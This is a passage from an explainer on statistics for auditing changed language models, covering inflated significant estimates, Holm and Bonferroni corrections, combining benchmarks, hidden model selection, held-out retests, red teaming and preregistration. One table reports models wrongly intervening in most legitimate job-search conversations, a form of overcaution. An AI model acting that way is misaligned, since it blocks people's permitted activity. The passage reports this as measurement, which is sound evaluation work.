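For a true drop of 5 points, about 9% of the significant results would show an improvement. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) shows that when power is below 50%, confidence intervals from significant results contain the true value less often than their stated level. For the 5-point drop, only 60% of the 95% intervals from significant results would contain the true value.

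Medical trials have the same problem. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) found a median power of 13% in the trials it examined. At that power, a significant estimate is about 2.9 times too large on average. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a more extreme case from the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, in which power was 6%, significant estimates were 9.7 times too large, and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

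A follow-up test will also be too small if its size is based on an exaggerated estimate. *The statistical significance filter leads to overconfident expectations of replicability* (2017) warns that researchers who base a power calculation on a significant result tend to overestimate their chance of repeating it. Suppose the true drop is 10 points but the first test measures 25. A developer who plans a follow-up to detect 25 points would use about ten families of five. That test would have a 20% chance of detecting the real drop, and raising the chance to 80% would take about 62 families. When the follow-up finds nothing significant, the developer may wrongly conclude that the first result was a false alarm.

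The exaggeration comes from attending only to significant results. If a developer reports every estimate, significant or not, the errors in each direction balance out over many tests. Another partial remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the typical effect of earlier changes. If the true effects of earlier changes averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best estimate for the running example would be 12.5 × 25/(25 + 100), or a drop of 2.5 points. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) cautions that this works only as well as the prior, and that a prior centred on too large an effect can make the exaggeration worse. For instance, a developer who has mostly tested mild compression would shrink the estimate for a drastic fine-tune far too much.

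## Selection, repeated testing and unrepresentative items

The intervals and p-values so far assume that the analyst planned one analysis in advance, on items that resemble the ones the developer cares about. In practice, a developer may use items that somebody chose because they were likely to fail, test several changed models on several benchmarks, and report the most striking result. No standard error formula corrects for selecting items or results in these ways.

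### More tests, more false alarms

If a change does no harm, a test at the 5% level still gives a false alarm about one time in 20. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, and with 20 tests it is 64%. Tests of several damage thresholds on the same items are correlated, which lowers these figures, but they stay above 5%. Adding items until the result is significant also raises the chance of a false alarm. It is about 14% for an analyst who tests at five evenly spaced points as the data come in.

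The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. In the running example, the sign-flip test on families gave p-values of 0.031 for damage in nats and 0.5 for right/wrong scores. A developer who would have reported harm if either result were significant should double the smaller p-value to 0.0625, which is not significant.

*Holm's method*, which Sture Holm published in 1979, gives the same protection and finds more real effects. The analyst sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. The table shows the method applied to counts that Kübler and colleagues published for a copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with only its weights stored in 8 bits. The p-values come from the exact McNemar test.

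| Benchmark | Answers lost | Answers gained | One-sided p | Multiplier | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 17 | 4 | 0.0036 | 6 | 0.022 |
| MUSR | 10 | 3 | 0.046 | 5 | 0.23 |
| MATH | 303 | 270 | 0.09 | 4 | 0.36 |
| IFEval | 30 | 26 | 0.34 | 3 | 1 |
| BBH | 79 | 83 | 0.65 | 2 | 1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 138 | 163 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |

Only the loss on GPQA remains significant. Without a correction, the developer would also have reported damage on MUSR.

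The shrinking multipliers keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. Suppose the copy is unharmed on four of the six benchmarks. When the analyst reaches the first of those four, at least four tests remain, so a false alarm requires a p-value below 0.05/4. The chance that any of those four p-values falls that low is at most 5%, however the tests are correlated.

### Combining several benchmarks

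Holm's method identifies which benchmarks got worse. For a single verdict on the whole model, Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine benchmarks.

The *pooled test* adds up the losses and gains and applies McNemar's test to the totals. Here there are 577 losses and 549 gains, so p is 0.21.

The *max drop test* uses the most extreme benchmark result as its test statistic. For each benchmark, the analyst divides the net loss by the square root of the number of discordant pairs. GPQA has the highest of the six values, at 2.84. The analyst then simulates a fair coin toss for every discordant pair on every benchmark, recomputes the six values, and repeats this many times. The highest value is at least 2.84 in 1.4% of the simulations.

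*Fisher's method* combines the p-values of all T benchmarks into

$$X = -2\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i$$

If the change is harmless and the benchmarks are independent, X follows a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. Here X is 25.3 with 12 degrees of freedom, so p is 0.013.

Kübler and colleagues compared the three tests in simulations of up to 20 benchmarks with 500 to 10,000 questions each. When the damage was the same on every benchmark, the pooled test detected it most often. When only one benchmark was damaged, the max drop test did best, because the undamaged benchmarks add noise to the pooled totals. Fisher's method came second in both cases. Another advantage of the pooled test is that its result doesn't depend on how the analyst divides the questions into benchmarks. Splitting MMLU-Pro into its 14 subjects, for example, would change the p-values of the other two tests but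 not that of the pooled test.

They suggest flagging a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%. This guarantees only that the false alarm rate stays below 15%, although it was lower in their simulations. The rule flags the 8-bit copy, whose smallest p-value is still only 0.04 after multiplying by three to correct for the three tests. But they tested six quantized copies of this model, so there were 18 p-values in all. Applying Holm's method to all 18 leaves strong evidence against the 4-bit copy and the copy with the quantized cache, but raises the smallest p-value for the 8-bit copy to 0.16.

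The right correction depends on the claim. A developer deciding whether to release this one copy needs to account for three tests, but one who wants to announce which of the six copies are damaged needs to account for 18. If the items come in families, the analyst should calculate each benchmark's p-value from its families before using Holm's or Fisher's method.

### Picking the best of several changed models

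A developer often tries several patches or compression settings and keeps the one with the best score. That score is usually too optimistic, because a patch can win by doing less damage or by being lucky on these items. Suppose several patches do equal damage, each patch's measured damage has standard error s, and the errors of any two patches have correlation r. On average, the best one will look better than it is by s√(1 − r) times the expected maximum of that many independent standard normal variables, which is 1.16 for five patches and about 2.0 for 27. With the running example's standard error of 10 points, the best of five patches with unrelated errors would look 12 points better than it is. If r is 0.8, the gap falls to 5 points, because luck shared by all the patches doesn't affect which one wins.

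Outsiders usually don't know how many versions a developer tried. Before one release, Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public comparison platform and released the best. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, test a published lead against the null hypothesis that none of the provider's variants is truly better than the rival model. For any number of variants and any minimum correlation between their scores, they calculate how large the best variant's lead could be by chance. They then report the largest number of variants for which the published lead remains significant.

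They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages accuracy over six benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the lead wasn't significant even if the provider had tried only one model, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Ordinary sampling error is therefore a bigger problem than hidden selection for most of these pairs.

Selection matters for the few clear leads. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 11 variants. For it to remain significant with 27, every pair of variants would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after Yang and Chen allow for uncertainty in their other inputs. A lead of 1.81 standard errors was not significant after correcting for even three variants. On a newer version of the leaderboard, a lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant with 27 variants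 under every correction they tried.

Nobody outside the company can check the correlation, and it depends on what the analyst resamples. In one set of five fine-tuned models, right/wrong results on individual questions had a correlation of 0.90, but the models' average scores had a correlation of only 0.46. The average gave equal weight to MMLU, with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K, with 1,319, so GSM8K contributed 91% of the variance, and the models agreed much less on it. When Yang and Chen resampled MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks, the correlation between average scores rose to 0.92.

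Unlike outsiders, a developer choosing among its own patches has the information to correct for the actual number of patches and their correlations. Retesting the winning patch on new families is simpler, and it also works when the developer designed later patches in response to earlier results, which Yang and Chen's method doesn't cover.

### Checking a discovery on new tasks

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, held back half their tasks for a retest of this kind. (This is not the Xu who studied housing scams.) They compared three workflows, or ways of organizing an agent, on 80 tasks from τ-bench, a test of agents that use tools to help customers. They ran each workflow twice on every task, for 480 runs per model. They used 40 tasks to pick the best workflow and to search for kinds of task on which its advantage disappeared. They then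 made no further changes to either choice and checked both on the other 40 tasks.

With the model Qwen3-8B, a workflow with added planning and verification did best on the first 40 tasks, gaining 3.75 points, or three runs out of 80. On the other 40 tasks, its gain was zero. With Qwen2.5-7B, a different workflow did best on the first 40 tasks, and its gain of 2.5 points on the other 40 was too small to confirm. None of the 20 planned claims, ten for each model, was confirmed.

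The test had little power, so these results don't show that the workflows are useless. In simulations with 40 tasks of very unequal weight, the researchers' most cautious method, which uses the t distribution with a Bonferroni correction, detected a ten-point loss only 4% of the time. Its intervals captured all the true values in 96–98% of simulations, compared with 91–94% for intervals based on a normal approximation.

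With 1,000 simulated tasks, splitting the data raised interval coverage slightly, from 91.6% when Xu and colleagues searched and confirmed on the same tasks to 93.6% when they used separate ones. Splitting is a bigger drawback in a small test. If the developer in the running example kept four families for confirmation, the smallest possible two-sided p-value from the sign-flip test would be 0.125. It makes more sense to check the damage in F on new families like it.

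Some findings will disappear on held-out test data, even in larger studies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), which examines what language models say about themselves, fixed 13 predictions after work on development data and then scored the test data once. Nine of the 13 predictions came out exactly as specified.

### Items that somebody searched for

Safety auditors often use red teaming, in which they write prompts to make a model fail and adjust each attempt based on the last. One severe failure proves that such failures exist, whereas a random sample of 40 items might miss them. But the share of attempts that succeed depends on the auditor's skill and persistence, so it doesn't estimate how often users will encounter the failure. *CART* (2026) describes an automated search of this kind and cautions that the share of tests the search allocates to each kind of risk "is not an estimate of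 real-world prevalence".

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that results can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they try and which tools the model can use. The upper limit of 7.2% for 40 clean items doesn't apply to 40 failed attacks, because it is valid only for a random sample of items. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Anthropic has called red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can help prepare for quantitative tests.

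Adding failures found by a search to a random sample makes the tail rate meaningless as an estimate of the rate in real use. If an auditor added 20 prompts with known severe damage to the running example, the rate would rise from 10% to 40% with no change in the model. An auditor can still test suspicious areas more heavily and get a valid rate by drawing items at random within each kind of request and weighting each kind's rate by its share of real use. Suppose coding requests make up half the test but only 5% of use, and the change severely damages 40% of coding requests and 1% of all others. The unweighted rate is 20.5%, but the rate in use is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 3%.

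In a paired test, it also matters which model the auditor searched for failures. Suppose both versions get every item right half the time, and the auditor keeps only the items that the original got wrong on one run. If those wrong answers count as the original's scores, it scores 0% and the changed model scores about 50%, so a change that had no effect looks like a large improvement. The same bias favors a patch tested only on the prompts that broke the old version. Running both models again on the chosen items removes this bias. But prompts tuned to the original's weaknesses may still not break a changed model that has just as many different weaknesses. For a fair comparison, the auditor has to search both models with equal effort.

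### Families that somebody designed

Someone has to write the items even when the goal isn't to find failures. The running example treats its eight families as a random sample, but there is no list of all possible templates to sample from.

Some researchers therefore limit what they conclude from their benchmarks' intervals. In *IBBench-Light*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether models carry out an instruction inside a document when the user asks them to, and leave it alone when the user asks only for a reference code. They built 144 pairs of prompts from 12 basic tasks. The best model got 25.7 percentage points more pairs right than the second best, and resampling whole tasks gave an interval of 3.5 to 46.5. But the sign-flip p-value was 0.059, or 0.117 after Holm's correction for six comparisons. They treat the ranking as descriptive and state that such designed samples "do not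 support population coverage claims". Xu and colleagues, whose housing-scam benchmark has 20 scenario families, caution against reading its intervals as "population-level deployment guarantees".

On the opposing view, an interval needs only a clearly stated population, which can be hypothetical. Kübler and colleagues accept that test questions may be hand-picked but still model them as independent draws from a distribution. Yang and Chen also treat a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger hypothetical set. The interval in the running example then describes how much the result would vary if the same people wrote another eight templates in the same way. This is useful because a result that could disappear with eight more templates from the same people can't support a claim about all users.

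Both benchmarks include a follow-up that helps test this view. Zhou and colleagues wrote 12 new tasks and retested one model, SmolLM2, which got 0.7% of pairs right. That is within its original interval of 0% to 15.3%, although the interval was wide and the retest used more precise weights. Xu and colleagues changed the topic of the conversations from housing to job searches. The table shows how often each model wrongly intervened in a legitimate conversation.

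| Model | Housing (95% interval) | Job search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% (0% to 0%) | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% (15% to 50%) | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2% (0% to 5%) | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 20% (5% to 40%) | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% (0% to 5%) | 85% |

The job-search figures come from only 20 legitimate conversations, but four of the five are far outside the housing intervals. Qwen2.5-7B also intervened in none of the 240 housing scams but 90% of the 80 job scams. An interval for a hypothetical population is therefore worth reporting, but only with a description of that population, which here would be more housing scenarios by the same authors.

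### An analysis plan for a small audit

An analyst can't correct for choices that nobody recorded. The best protection is a short plan, which the analyst writes and dates before seeing any scores from the changed model. For the running example, it might contain the following:

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Models | One changed model, with any later patch counted as another test |
| Families | Eight templates of five items each, with no additions after the first results |
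| Estimand | Mean damage over new templates of this kind, with every template counting equally |
| Threshold for severe damage | 1 nat, with 0.5 and 2 nats as alternatives |
| Margins | 0.5 nats for mean damage and 5% for the tail rate |
| Test | One-sided 95% upper limit from the t distribution on family means |
| Exclusions | Only items with a faulty question or reference answer, judged without seeing either model's score |
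| Scoring | Fixed software and settings for both models, with an empty answer counted as wrong |

Writing this down before the first run would have shown that 40 items are too few to establish that the tail rate is below 5%.

Evaluators need to specify scoring rules in as much detail as the statistical test. Singh changed only the filter that extracts a model's final answer, and the model's measured accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23% to 57%. When Zhou and colleagues let Phi-4-mini stop at a second end-of-answer marker, its score rose from 0 to 62 correct pairs out of 144.

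Exclusions can also decide a result. The plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a test of omissions in medical answers, was to leave out empty outputs and average the scores within each scenario. The main analysis instead used individual responses and gave GPT-5.2's empty outputs a score of 4, although the paper also reports the planned version. In that version, the result was significant for five of the six models but not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). Leaving out failed runs can be just as misleading, because they aren't a random subset. A model that fails once is more likely to fail again (Sarkar, *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, 2026). If the changed model crashes on an item and the analyst drops that item, the results won't show the failure.

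Sarkar's study also shows how an unplanned choice can affect a ranking. It measured how consistently eight models extract the same structure from a prompt, and some prompts had results from more than one round of testing. Two reasonable rules for merging the rounds gave different scores for four of the models and overall results that differed by 7 percentage points.

Even a written plan can be ambiguous. Singh's plan for auditing published claims of equivalence set a margin of 2 points and also called for using any margin stated in a claim. Singh first counted the largest drop that each source reported as a stated margin. This raised the number of claims with too few items from one to five, and another ruling then lowered it to four. But no source had stated a margin, so Singh withdrew that reading in a dated amendment, and the number went back to one. Running the whole analysis on the no-change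 control first would reveal some of these ambiguities before they can do harm.

The preregistration for one study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) is a good template for a longer plan. It fixes the margins, the groups of hypotheses that share a correction, the bootstrap settings and the stopping rules, and it keeps the test items sealed until the plan is final. It also states that the plan was written after two earlier studies had shown the likely pattern of results.

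A team that tests one version after another can write the plan even earlier, before anyone has built the next version. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) committed to its data sets, exclusion rules and thresholds in March 2026, before the models it would test existed. The first eligible model to appear, Grok 4.20, was the confirmatory test, and the next five were exploratory.
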